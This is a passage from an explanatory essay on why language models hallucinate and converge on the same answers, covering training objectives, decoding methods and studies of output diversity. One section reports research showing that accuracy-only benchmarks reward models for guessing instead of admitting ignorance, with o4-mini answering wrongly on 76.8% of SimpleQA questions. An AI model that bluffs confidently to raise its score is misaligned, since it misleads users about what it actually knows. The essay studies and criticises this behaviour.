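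Likelihood training should push δ toward zero in any model that can make a simple adjustment to its probabilities. Suppose the statements above the threshold make up 80% of the text, but the model gives them only 70% of its probability. Scaling all of those probabilities up by the same factor would lower the average penalty. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything never states a falsehood, but people who write about birthdays mostly give a date, so the model has a large δ and a much higher penalty.

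Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only know the ones it has read. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many it has not read using Alan Turing's idea that the share of a sample seen exactly once is about the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthday statements in a corpus are the only mention of that person's birthday, then about 20% of further questions from the same source will concern people whose birthday never appeared. A model that imitates its corpus gives a date anyway, and 364 dates out of 365 are wrong. The birthdays seen once are used to estimate how many are missing from the corpus, and the model does not necessarily get those birthdays wrong.

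The exact theorem subtracts corrections that shrink as the corpus grows. With a δ of zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 19% for a billion birthday statements but only about 8% for a million. Kalai and colleagues also describe a method that achieves a δ of zero with an error rate of about 20%, so the bound is close to the best possible for large corpora.

The argument goes back to *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, which did not cover questions or the option of not answering. *Innovation* (2026) notes that one of the earlier paper's bounds becomes uninformative once the corpus is large enough compared with the number of unseen statements. Kalai and Vempala's second version avoids this weakness but needs a further assumption.

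Facts that appear only once in the training data don't account for every hallucination. Models seldom get a country's capital wrong, as the theory predicts, because capitals appear often in text. But the titles of books and articles also appear repeatedly, and models have been notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that these errors could arise because the model fits its training data poorly.

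A model that invents a birthday is hardly repeating a consensus, since its answer resembles what people wrote only in form. The remedy also differs from the one for common falsehoods. More text about the person would supply the missing date, but more of the usual text about ostriches would only reinforce the myth.

### Why the guessing survives

After likelihood training, developers can teach a model to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues attribute the slow progress on this to how benchmarks are scored. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and the tenth gave only partial credit. Under such scoring, any guess that might be right is better than no answer, and developers choose between models partly by their scores.

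*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the paper, illustrates this with two OpenAI models and SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last column below is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Score if an error costs a point |
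|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

o4-mini answers more questions correctly, but it is wrong nearly four times as often as the other model. A model that never answered would score zero in the last column, better than either model.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the marking scheme in the question. If an answer is wanted only from a model that is more than 75% sure, a correct answer should earn one point and a wrong answer should lose three, because the expected gain from answering at exactly 75% is zero (0.75 − 0.25 × 3). When told that only correct answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini answered almost everything and got 21.8% right, against 20.2% for o4-mini. Its accuracy had been lower before because it held back guesses.

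In February 2026, researchers tested a simple precaution on four models then at or near the frontier: the model answers twice and declines to answer if the two answers disagree. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from about 28% to 9%, but it also cut correct ones from 71% to 61%, so the safer system looks worse on an ordinary leaderboard. When the questions stated the marking scheme, versions of the precaution raised all four models' average scores at every penalty tested for wrong answers. The precaution helps with birthdays the model doesn't know, because two guesses seldom match. It would not help with the ostrich myth, because the model gives the same wrong answer both times.

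This shows that the tests reward guessing. It is less certain that they are the main reason models still guess, because the experiments didn't cover developers' decisions. GPT-5-mini is a partial counterexample, since OpenAI released it after o4-mini even though it answered fewer of these questions correctly, and it made far fewer errors.

### Scattered errors and a coherent false rule

Likelihood training should arguably favour the truth at least some of the time. The average penalty also measures how short the text could be made by compressing it with the model's probabilities. One correct rule for multiplication helps predict the result of every multiplication in the corpus, while learning a careless slip helps predict only that slip. A model that learns general rules more easily than separate exceptions should therefore learn the correct rule and miss many of the slips.

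Krestnikov (2026), in *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth*, tested this on small models trained only on worked mathematics problems, half of them solved correctly and half wrongly. The wrong solutions contained random slips in one condition, and in the other followed a single false rule for each type of problem, such as taking a × b to be a × (b − 1). He then gave each model new problems, each paired with one right and one wrong solution. Models trained on random slips assigned the correct solution a higher probability in 83% of pairs, compared with close to 50% for models trained on the false rules.

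The method had a flaw, which Krestnikov explains in a revised version. Suppose half of the texts solve a problem correctly and the rest are spread evenly over five different mistakes. A model that copies these shares exactly assigns a probability of 50% to the correct solution and 10% to each mistake. Although the model has no preference for truth, the correct solution wins every pairwise comparison because it is more common than any single mistake. Greedy decoding beat the simulated experts of Abreu and colleagues for the same reason.

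The revised version compares the probability of the correct solution with the combined probability of all the mistakes. A model that only copies the corpus should give the correct solution about 50%. The preference for truth remains, but it is much smaller. At 86 million parameters, the correct solution got 59% when the mistakes were random, and on one of two corpora the smaller models showed no preference. In another experiment, one digit of the problem determined which mistake the corpus contained, so a model could learn to predict the mistake.

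| Wrong half of the corpus | Share of the correct solution, 474 million parameters | Share of the correct solution, 3.08 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Random slips | 54.9% | 56.6% |
| One coherent false rule | 49.9% | 49.3% |
| Mistakes predictable from one digit | 43.4% | 43.7% |

Truth has an advantage here only when the errors are unpredictable. The last row is harder to interpret because Krestnikov can't tell whether the models shifted toward the false answers or were just less confident about the correct one. He has also withdrawn the claim that the preference grows as the false system takes longer to describe. He still attributes the results to compression, but he did not measure it.

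A model with the lowest possible penalty would give the correct solution a probability equal to its share of the corpus, so the preference for truth is a failure to fit the corpus. When only one solution in five was correct and the other four contained random slips, the 86-million-parameter models gave the correct one 36% of the probability instead of 20%. Poor fit favours the truth here, but it can also bias a model toward the common view, as it did with the specialist textbook. The preference for truth might disappear with a better fit. It showed no sign of shrinking between 418 million and 3.08 billion parameters, but those models had seen less than half of their training data.

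Models favour coherent errors when those errors are in the majority. When 60% of the solutions used the false rule, the models ranked the false answer higher in 72% of pairs, and when 80% did, they ranked it higher in 90%. Krestnikov found that models didn't favour the truth in ordinary prose either. After he swapped names in Wikipedia articles by one fixed scheme, models ranked the true version of a new paragraph higher slightly less than half the time.

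In an early test, when the problems included a step that checked the result, the smallest model favoured the correct solution in about 71% of pairs, even though the false rule was coherent. This tentatively supports the idea that truths reinforce each other, and it would fit with a false rule being consistent by itself but conflicting with other parts of the text. However, the figure comes from the older pairwise method, and the revised version of the paper doesn't repeat the test with the better method.

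### Working out who is writing

Errors also cluster by writer, and a model can use that to lower its penalty. Suppose one writer in ten is careful and always answers C, the correct answer. Of the others, two thirds answer A and one third answer B. Over the whole corpus, this gives the familiar 60% for A, 30% for B and 10% for C.

Now suppose the writer has already answered a different hard question correctly in the same document. Careful writers always do this, and the others do it one time in ten. The chance that this writer is careful is then 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1), or 53%, which is also the best probability to assign to C. After two correct answers, it is 92%. A model that tracks how reliable the writer seems will predict such documents much better than one that assigns 60/30/10 every time, so training rewards this tracking.

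Real models seem to do something like this. Krestnikov cites work by Joshi and colleagues (2024), who link truthfulness to the kinds of sources in the training text and find that models favour statements associated with reliable sources. He also cites several groups who have found that models internally represent whether a statement is true. Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that true and false statements differ in a simple, regular way in a model's internal activity. Ravfogel and colleagues (2025) propose that, as in the example above, true statements tend to occur together, so it helps a model to record whether the text so far has been true.

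A model can represent the truth and still output something else. Li and colleagues (2023) report a 40% gap between what a model represents internally as true and what it generates. We would expect a predictor of human text to show such a gap, because in an unreliable document the most probable next statement is often one that the model represents as false.

This evidence goes against the broad reading of Resnik's argument, that models can't distinguish myths from facts. It doesn't affect his nurse example, because all three of his statements are true of most nurses. Even a perfect ability to tell true from false would not lead a model to treat the third statement differently.

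### Which falsehoods should last

Arithmetic slips, misspellings and garbled dates should mostly disappear from a model's most probable answers, because each particular error is rare and follows no rule. They can still appear in samples at temperature 1, roughly as often as people make them.

The ostrich myth should be more persistent, since everyone who repeats it makes the same mistake. But zoologists don't make it, so a prompt that reads like a zoology textbook should produce the right answer. Even a coherent conspiracy theory can depend on context in this way. If the people who believe it write in a recognisable style, a model would repeat it mainly in documents that begin in that style.

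Falsehoods that careful writers share are the hardest to remove. The geologists who rejected continental drift before 1930 did so in textbooks and journals, with coherent arguments. If a model were trained on writing from that time, signs of a competent author would make it more likely to give the wrong answer. Prompting it to write like an expert would not help, and neither would training it on more text from the same period.

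## How choosing the most probable text changes the answer

A model that has learned the shares 60/30/10 gives the correct answer, C, a probability of 10%. How often a user sees C also depends on the decoding method, the rule for choosing text from the model's probabilities. Most of these rules favour probable text, so they can make the most common answer appear more often than its 60% share without any change to the model.

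### Rules for picking the next token

Temperature works by raising each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature and rescaling the results to add up to 1. At temperature 0.5 the power is 2, so 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, which rescale to about 78%, 20% and 2%. Lowering the temperature is a form of sharpening, which means moving probability from less probable answers to the most probable ones. (Training on raters' preferences can sharpen a model too.)

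In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) proposed nucleus sampling, which drops the least probable tokens. It keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen threshold, then samples from them in proportion to their probabilities.

| Decoding method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling at temperature 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
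| Sampling at temperature 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| Nucleus sampling, threshold 0.9 | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% | 0% |

With a threshold of 0.95, nucleus sampling would keep all three answers and leave their probabilities unchanged.

Samplers drop improbable tokens because plain sampling from the models of 2019 often produced gibberish. Those models gave too much total probability to tens of thousands of tokens that were each very improbable, an error that likelihood training penalizes only lightly. In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) proved that a suitable cut-off can guarantee that every remaining token could really occur. But a cut-off can remove rare truths along with nonsense, since both are improbable.

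Beam search looks for the text that is most probable as a whole. Greedy decoding can miss it, because a probable first word may lead only to improbable sentences. Beam search keeps several partial texts, say ten, extends each with every possible token, and keeps the ten most probable results. It repeats this until the most probable one is complete.

### The likeliest sequence of coin flips

When an answer is one word long, the most probable answer is also the one a model gives most often, but the most probable long text may almost never occur. *Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with 100 flips of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence is 100 heads, which is about 11 million (1.5⁴⁰) times as probable as any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails. But about 1.4 × 10²⁸ sequences have exactly 60 heads, and only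 one has 100. The chance of 100 heads is about 7 × 10⁻²³, while the chance of between 50 and 70 heads is about 97%.

Heads is still the best guess for each flip, but together those guesses make a sequence that a real coin would practically never produce.

Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, can make a language model repeat itself. Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 Large (762 million parameters) continue the openings of 5,000 web pages for up to 200 tokens, then counted how many passages ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. Under greedy decoding 73.66% did, compared with 0.28% of passages written by people. Sampling at temperature 1 gave 0.22%, and nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.95 gave 0.36%. The model's learned probabilities were the same each time, so the loops came from the decoding method. Each repetition of a phrase makes the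 next one more probable, which keeps the loop going.

Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that people avoid stating the obvious, so human writing repeatedly includes less predictable words. They add that models trained one word at a time are "forced to favor the lowest common denominator", which is close to the critics' claim. Their measurements don't fit this well. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model has at each token. It was 12.4 for human text, 1.5 for greedy text and 22.7 for text sampled at temperature 1. The sampled text was *less* predictable than human writing, so the lowest common denominator appeared only when the decoding method picked the most probable tokens.

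*A Fundamental Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (Tan, Valvoda and colleagues, 2024) summarises earlier studies in which human judgements of a text's quality similarly rise with its probability up to a point and then fall.

### Translations with no words

Developers of machine translation long tried to output the single most probable translation. They used beam search, which is only approximate, so nobody knew what an exact search would find. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) made the search exact. Because every added token lowers the probability of a text, their program can abandon a partial translation once it is less probable than the best complete one found so far.

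They used exact search to find a model's most probable German translation of each of 2,169 English sentences. For 51.8% of the sentences, that translation was empty. Exact search scored 2.1 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, while beam search with ten partial translations scored 30.3. Beam search missed the most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences, and those misses kept its output usable.

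Stahlberg and Byrne considered this a serious fault in the model. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, put more of the blame on searching for the most probable translation. They trained models to translate between English and German, Nepali or Sinhala, and drew 1,000 samples for each sentence. Depending on the languages, between 7% and 29% of sentences similar to the training data had at least one empty translation among their samples. Those sentences averaged 1.2 empty translations per 1,000 samples. An empty translation can be this rare and still be the most probable one, because a great many acceptable translations share the remaining probability. The samples mostly matched human translations in length and word choice. Beam search output matched less well and was usually too short.

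However, a single sample can be a poor translation even when the samples as a whole match the statistics of human translations. On METEOR, another measure of overlap with human translations, single samples averaged 25.9 and beam search 29.4. Eikema and Aziz got 30.2 by drawing 30 samples and keeping the one most similar to the others on average, a method called minimum Bayes risk decoding. This method avoids empty translations because they resemble none of the other samples. It also picks a kind of consensus, but many different wordings can contribute to it, whereas a search for the most probable text counts each exact wording separately.

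Researchers disagree about why the most probable text is so often bad. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, argue that even a model that makes no errors can have this problem. Suppose one training example in a thousand has an empty translation by mistake, and a sentence has 10,000 equally common good translations. Each good translation has a probability of about 0.01%, while the empty one has 0.1%. The empty translation would therefore be the mode, or most probable output, of a model that copied this corpus perfectly. Yoshida and colleagues found that bad modes of various kinds persisted in LLaMA-7B, a much larger general-purpose model.

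Eikema (2024), in *The Effect of Generalisation on the Inadequacy of the Mode*, doubts that this covers every case, because other researchers found that models still gave empty translations a higher probability than human ones when the training data contained no empty translations. He suspects that models generalise to new contexts by treating different contexts as alike, which spreads probability across too many outputs, but he has not tested this. He also points out that the most probable output is known to be adequate in grammar correction, where few answers are acceptable.

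### Is the training objective at fault?

The best-known case against likelihood training itself is *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019), which argues that "the likelihood objective itself is at fault" for dull and repetitive text. First, likelihood training fits all the probabilities and puts little emphasis on which token is most probable, although greedy decoding depends entirely on that. Second, it uses only text from the corpus, so the model is never trained to continue its own output, where one mistake can lead to more.

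Their remedy, unlikelihood training, adds a second penalty at each position:

added penalty = −α Σ ln(1 − q(c))

Here q(c) is the model's probability for an unwanted token c, and α weights the penalty. The unwanted tokens are those already in the text, except the actual next token. If α is 1, a repeated token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the penalty, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds only 0.01. In a second stage the model writes its own continuations, and training lowers the probability of any phrase it repeats.

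Under beam search, the share of repeated four-word sequences fell from 52.3% to 1.3%, close to the 0.6% in human text. Perplexity on new text rose only from 25.6 to 26.7. Crowdworkers preferred the new model's text in 82% of comparisons when both models used beam search. When the old model used nucleus sampling, they preferred the new model's text in 59%, which could be due to chance. A smaller group of language researchers preferred it in 83% of those comparisons.

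Changing the training can therefore fix the repetition, but that does not prove that likelihood training caused it. Some of the evidence is that the model's most probable next token had already appeared in the previous 128 words 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the next token people actually wrote. A perfect model of the biased coin would show a similar gap, because its top choice is always heads, while the real coin lands heads only 60% of the time.

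Later work points to another cause, the training data. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) reports that repetition in the training data correlates strongly with repetition in the output. It concludes that earlier remedies, including those aimed at the likelihood objective, worked mainly because they penalised repetition in the data.

*The Hyperfitting Phenomenon* (2024) describes models that were given further likelihood training on a very small set of texts until the penalty was close to zero. The models then predicted new text much worse, but their greedy output became more varied and closer to what people prefer. Li, Ding and colleagues (2026) showed in *Beyond Temperature* that lowering the temperature doesn't have the same effect, because the extra training changes which tokens rank first.

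If more likelihood training can cure the repetition, the objective can't be the only cause. Welleck and colleagues were right about the narrower point that a low average penalty does not guarantee that the most probable text is good. *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon* adds that nobody has a definitive explanation for the repetition.

### Chess models that beat their teachers

When a task has a right answer, choosing the most probable output can help a great deal. Zhang and colleagues trained three 50-million-parameter chess models on lists of moves from Lichess games, without giving them the board or the rules. The first model learned only from players rated up to 1000, the second up to 1300, and the third up to 1500. At temperature 0.001, where a model almost always chooses its most probable move, the first two played at a rating of about 1500. The third did no better than the best players in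 its data.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a model that fits its data perfectly cannot outperform the best player it learned from at temperature 1, provided each position is equally likely to come from any of the players. The model's probability for a move is then the average of the players' probabilities, so its expected result is the average of theirs, which can't exceed the best player's. Lowering the temperature shifts probability toward the move the players favour as a group, which amounts to a vote among them.

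Most of the benefit of lowering the temperature came from a small number of positions. Lowering it from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The share of moves that matched the top-ranked move of Stockfish, a strong chess program, rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. A weak player may do reasonably well until one serious blunder, and different players make different blunders.

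Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed to improve because its data were less varied, and they did find less variety in the stronger players' moves. On their account, a player rated 1000 plays like a 1500 who makes random mistakes, but a 1500 does not play like a 2000 who makes random mistakes. Most of the mistakes that remain at 1500 would then be shared among players, and a vote cannot remove those. They describe the improvement as "just denoising of errors" and claim no evidence of new ideas.

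### Scattered and shared errors

The same calculation explains both the success in chess and the failure on the question with answers A, B and C. In a second example question, 30% of texts give the correct answer and the rest are split evenly among seven mistakes. The table gives the probability of the correct answer.

| Texts in the corpus | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0.25 | Greedy |
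|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% correct, seven mistakes at 10% each | 30% | 56% | 92% | 100% |
| 10% correct, mistakes at 60% and 30% | 10% | 2% | 0.07% | 0% |

Most writers are wrong in both cases. Sharpening removes the scattered errors in the first row and entrenches the shared error in the second.

At temperature 0.5, an answer's probability changes from p to p² divided by the sum of all the squared probabilities. That sum is the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers match. An answer therefore becomes more likely exactly when p is above the collision probability, and less likely when p is below it. The collision probability is 0.16 for the first question, so a correct answer at 0.30 becomes more likely. It is 0.46 for the second, so both B and C become less likely.

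The effect of sharpening also depends on the context. In the specialist textbooks where 90% of texts give C, temperature 0.5 raises C to 99.4%, whereas the same temperature nearly eliminates C in general text. A prompt that shifts the probabilities even moderately can therefore have a large effect on the answer the user sees.

### Sharpening whole answers

Lowering the temperature sharpens the distribution for each token separately. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) instead sharpened the distribution over whole texts. They raised the probability of each complete text to the fourth power and sampled from the result, a method they call power sampling.

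Low-temperature sampling and power sampling can favour different answers. Suppose people phrase answer A in twelve ways and answer B in six, each with a probability of 5%, and phrase answer C in only one way, with a probability of 10%. If the first token determines the answer but not its wording, sampling at temperature 0.25 produces A 94% of the time. Power sampling with the equivalent exponent of 4 produces C 47% of the time, A 35% and B 18%.

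Power sampling favours first steps that lead to a few very probable texts over first steps that lead to many improbable ones. Karan and Du think this suits reasoning, where a step can look plausible and still leave the model with no good way to continue. But the method weights texts by how probable they are, not by whether they are true. If a myth had one stock phrasing and people expressed the truth in many ways, power sampling would make the model more likely to repeat the myth.

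No program can calculate these probabilities for every possible text, so Karan and Du approximate them. The model writes a block of 192 tokens, goes back to a random point, and rewrites everything after it. The program then keeps either the old version or the new one, usually the more probable one. This rewriting and selection happens ten times per block, so the method generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

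They tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model for mathematics, and compared it with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

| Method | Competition mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

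Power sampling comes close to reinforcement learning without further training or information about which answers are correct. On the mathematics problems, though, low temperature alone accounts for 19.4 of the 25.2 points that power sampling gains. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *Sample Where You Struggle* that the sharpened distribution differs from the original mainly at a few points where the model is very uncertain, much as the chess models improved mainly in a few positions. A faster method in *Power-SMC* (2026) matched or beat the original sampler in 13 of 16 combinations of model and test.

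All this depends on the assumption that continuations with higher probability under the model are also more often correct, which a follow-up with the same main title, *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), states explicitly. The assumption seems to fail on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports a test of a 4-billion-parameter base model on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American high-school students. Power sampling solved 13.75% of the 30 problems from 2025, compared with 13.33% for greedy decoding, and 10.00% of 90 problems from earlier years, compared with 11.11%. With power sampling, the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%.

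## How similar the answers of different models are

A decoding rule can make one model repeat itself, but it can make models from Google and OpenAI agree only if both have learned to rank the same answer first. If they have, asking several assistants tells a user little more than asking one. Researchers have mostly tested agreement between models on requests with many acceptable answers, so their results are more about the variety of answers than their accuracy.

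### Naming a tree

Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, put 96 short requests to 105 models from more than twenty developers. A typical request is "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." Each model got each request eight times, with no standing instructions and a requested temperature of 1. Because the answers are single words, a program can merge plurals and spelling variants, then check whether two answers match exactly.

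In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of all the answers. Oak made up 95% of the answers for trees, hammer 95% for tools and Sahara 99% for deserts. In the median category, the most common answer made up 58%. The models agreed least about virtues, where the most common answer, honesty, made up 23%. The request "Pick a word" allowed any English word, but the 816 answers contained only 122 different words, and 46% of the answers were "serendipity".

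The one-word limit does not seem to cause the agreement. When Parikh removed it, oak was still the most common answer at 95%, and apple made up 84% of the fruit answers, compared with 83% before. The limit did affect names. The most common painter changed from Picasso to Vincent van Gogh when it was removed.

When models don't give the most common answer, they mostly give the same second one. Of the answers that named a condiment other than ketchup, 91% were mustard. Asking for an *unusual* fruit raised the number of different fruits named by the 44 models given this request from 4 to 12, but 78% of the answers were durian or rambutan.

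Parikh also scores each model by how unusual its answers are. The surprisal of an answer, measured in bits, is

surprisal = −log₂ [(n + 1) / (N + V)]

where n is how often all the other models gave that answer, N is the total number of answers they gave, and V is the number of different answers. The added 1 keeps the result finite when no other model gave the answer. Suppose the other 104 models named 832 trees of ten kinds, and 790 of them were oaks. A model that says "oak" gets 0.09 bits, and one that names a tree nobody else named gets 9.7. A model's score is its average over all its answers, and each extra bit means that its answers are half as probable among the other models.

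The scores run from 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Phi-4, a small Microsoft model. The second-highest score is 3.68. The large developers' main assistants mostly score near the bottom of the range, while models with little post-training, or with post-training for playing characters, mostly score near the top.

A model can get a high score by consistently giving an unusual answer or by varying its answers. Claude Fable 5 named gouda as a cheese eight times out of eight. WizardLM-2's originality came from sampling. It scored 3.04 at temperature 1, but only 0.94 when Parikh requested temperature 0, the lowest score of any model in that test, because its most probable answers were the usual ones. Parikh could not separate these two causes for every model, because 47 of the 105 services ignored the temperature setting.

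Reasoning before answering also made the answers more conventional. Among 25 models that let users turn reasoning off, the average score was 1.54 bits with reasoning and 2.10 bits without it.

### The same question put to people

Parikh also compares the models with people, using an older psychology study in which American students listed members of categories such as trees, and researchers recorded each student's first answer. Twenty of the study's categories match the census.

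| | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of the leading answer | 69% | 36% |
| Oak, among trees | 95% | 31% |
| Orange, among fruits | 0.4% | 14% |
| Tomato, among vegetables | 0.2% | 11% |

The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of the 20 categories. The exceptions were occupations, where the two groups were almost tied, and countries, where 66% of the students named the United States and the models named it twice in 820 answers.

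The match is imperfect because the students listed as many items as they could, while each model gave one word. The shared categories also tend to have an obvious leading answer. Students at American universities around 2004 were probably less varied than people in general, which would understate the gap in variety between models and people. Counting eight answers from each model could also distort the comparison, so Parikh gave each model a single vote in the 14 categories with complete human data. The leading answer then got 75% of the models' votes, against 34% of the students'.

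In those 14 categories, the models' favourite was the same as the students' only five times. If models simply gave the most common human answer, the two should match more often. Still, 92% of the models' choices were words that at least one student had also given. The favourites could differ because the people who write most of the text online have different preferences from these students.

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, compared the answers of language models and people on three standard creativity tests. One of them, the Alternative Uses Task, asks for unusual uses of an everyday object. The models' answers were much more like one another than the people's were.

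### Why word frequency is the wrong explanation

Parikh used a large database of word frequencies to test the simplest explanation of this similarity based on likelihood training, which is that models give the words they have read most often. The models' leading answer in each category took 63% of the total on average. It would have taken 12% if models had drawn from all the answers any model gave for that category in proportion to how common the words are in text.

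The method favours the frequency account in two ways. It includes only words that models gave, and it counts a word's uses in every sense, including senses unrelated to the category.

The leading answer was the most frequent word on the list in only 14 of the 96 categories. A low temperature can't explain this mismatch, because lowering the temperature never changes which answer is the most probable. "Potato" is about three times as common in text as "carrot", but carrot made up 92% of the 828 vegetables named, and potato was named only 4 times. "Serendipity" ranked 113th in frequency among the 122 words that models picked. Frequency has some influence, since more common words tended to get more answers within a category (an average rank correlation of 0.30).

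Parikh's test therefore rules out raw word frequency, but likelihood training rewards models for matching how often words appear in a given context, not overall. People often write about potatoes, mostly in recipes, but this is weak evidence of how they reply when asked to name a vegetable. Among the students, the most common answer had an average share of 36%. A model that copied people's replies exactly could therefore give far more concentrated answers than we would expect from the 12%, even with no bias in its training.

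Parikh tested this directly by checking how four base models ranked, by probability, about six of the most common answers in each category. Depending on the model, the census's leading answer ranked first in 56% to 68% of the categories, compared with 17% by chance. Much of the agreement about which answer comes first therefore exists before post-training, although Parikh's tests of later training stages suggest that supervised fine-tuning does the most to make models actually give that answer. These base models are recent, so some of the preference might also come from text that earlier assistants wrote.

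### Mottos, metaphors and the problem of a baseline

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,070 open-ended requests from records of real chatbot conversations into a dataset called Infinity-Chat. They tested models on 100 of these requests, sampling 50 answers per request from each model.

The researchers compared whole passages with an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions, and lists that point in the same direction have a similarity score of 1. When one model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from Alibaba produced the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about success and wealth.

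These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two answers to the same request would be anyway. Jiang and colleagues report that randomly paired answers score between 0.1 and 0.2, but those pairs mostly answer different requests. A slogan for a phone case and an explanation of photosynthesis would score low whoever wrote them. In the current version of the paper, Jiang and colleagues accept that the random pairs are not a baseline for answers to the same request.

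Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) proposed a stricter comparison in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, using answers shared by Jiang and colleagues. They looked at pairs of answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. To identify these pairs, they had a language model label the idea in each answer and, separately, grouped the answers' embeddings into clusters.

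| Pairs compared | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Same request, any two answers (Jiang and colleagues) | 81% | 61% |
| Same request, different ideas by label | 54% | 20% |
| Same request, different ideas by cluster | 61% | 32% |

The first row comes from a sampling method meant to increase variety, and the ordinary method gave figures at least as high. A score above 0.8 is weak evidence that two answers share an idea, because 20% to 32% of pairs with different ideas also score that high. But pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so the stricter comparison makes the effect smaller but doesn't remove it.

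The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is the request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted embeddings of 25 models' answers in two dimensions and saw two main groups, one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues object that such a plot discards most of the information in the embeddings. They had a language model read 2,150 of the original study's answers, from 43 models, and record what each compared time to. A river appeared in 90.2% of them and weaving in only 3.3%, and many other comparisons had small shares. There was no second large group, and the river was even more dominant than the plot suggested.

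Time is also a favourable example for the original claim. Schaeffer and colleagues collected new answers from 15 models on twelve topics, and by their measures, answers from the same model varied least when the topic was time.

They question another of the study's measurements. Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar answers to each request and found that they came from about eight models on average. If each model's answers were distinctive, all 50 might come from one model. If it made no difference which model wrote an answer, the 50 would come from about 22 of the 25 models. Eight is closer to the first case, but nobody knows what the figure would be for 25 different people.

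The biggest gap in this evidence is the lack of a human comparison. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so a model that uses that comparison most of the time might be copying human writers accurately. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online in a small pilot, but did not use the results because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

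The census avoids the threshold problem by matching words exactly, and it includes a human comparison, but it covers only one-word answers. For longer answers, there is evidence that models tend to converge on the same ideas, but no reliable estimate of how much more they do so than people.

### How many different claims models make

If answers about the Berlin Wall lack variety, some facts may never come up. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) measured how varied the answers of 27 models were on 155 topics. They asked about each topic in 200 ways, such as requesting an essay on it, and used another model to split the answers into about 70 million claims. A program then grouped claims that imply each other, so that two wordings of the same fact counted once.

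They report variety as an effective number of claims, which is *e* raised to the power of the entropy. Ten equally common claims give a value of 10, and rare claims add less than common ones. In the 60/30/10 example, the effective number of answers is about 2.5.

The baseline was the text of up to 40 web pages from a Google search for the topic. It had an effective number of 3,110 claims on average, compared with 2,621 for GPT-5, the most varied model. GPT-5 was therefore about 16% less varied than search. The University of Copenhagen's press release about the study, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), wrongly gives this figure as 18.7%, which is how much more varied search was than GPT-5. Wright and colleagues think the true gap is larger, because their sample covers a smaller share of what the web pages contain than of what the models can produce.

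Most models were much further behind. The average without access to documents was about 940. Giving the models paragraphs from search results raised the average by about 660. Larger models were less varied than smaller ones. Wright and colleagues suspect this is because larger models memorise more of their training text.

However, the measure doesn't check whether claims are true, so invented facts can raise a model's score. Small models may be more varied partly because they make more varied mistakes, and the study cannot separate that from a wider range of knowledge. Web pages contain errors too, so some of the variety that search results have and model answers lack may be of no value to the reader.

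Another comparison shows more clearly that models leave things out. Wright and colleagues compared the models' claims about the people and history of eight countries with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. For five countries, the models covered significantly more of the variety in the English articles than in the local ones, and the reverse was true for none, though the researchers asked all the questions in English. A model can say only correct things about a country's history and still leave out much of what people there have written about it.

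### Whether models are growing more alike

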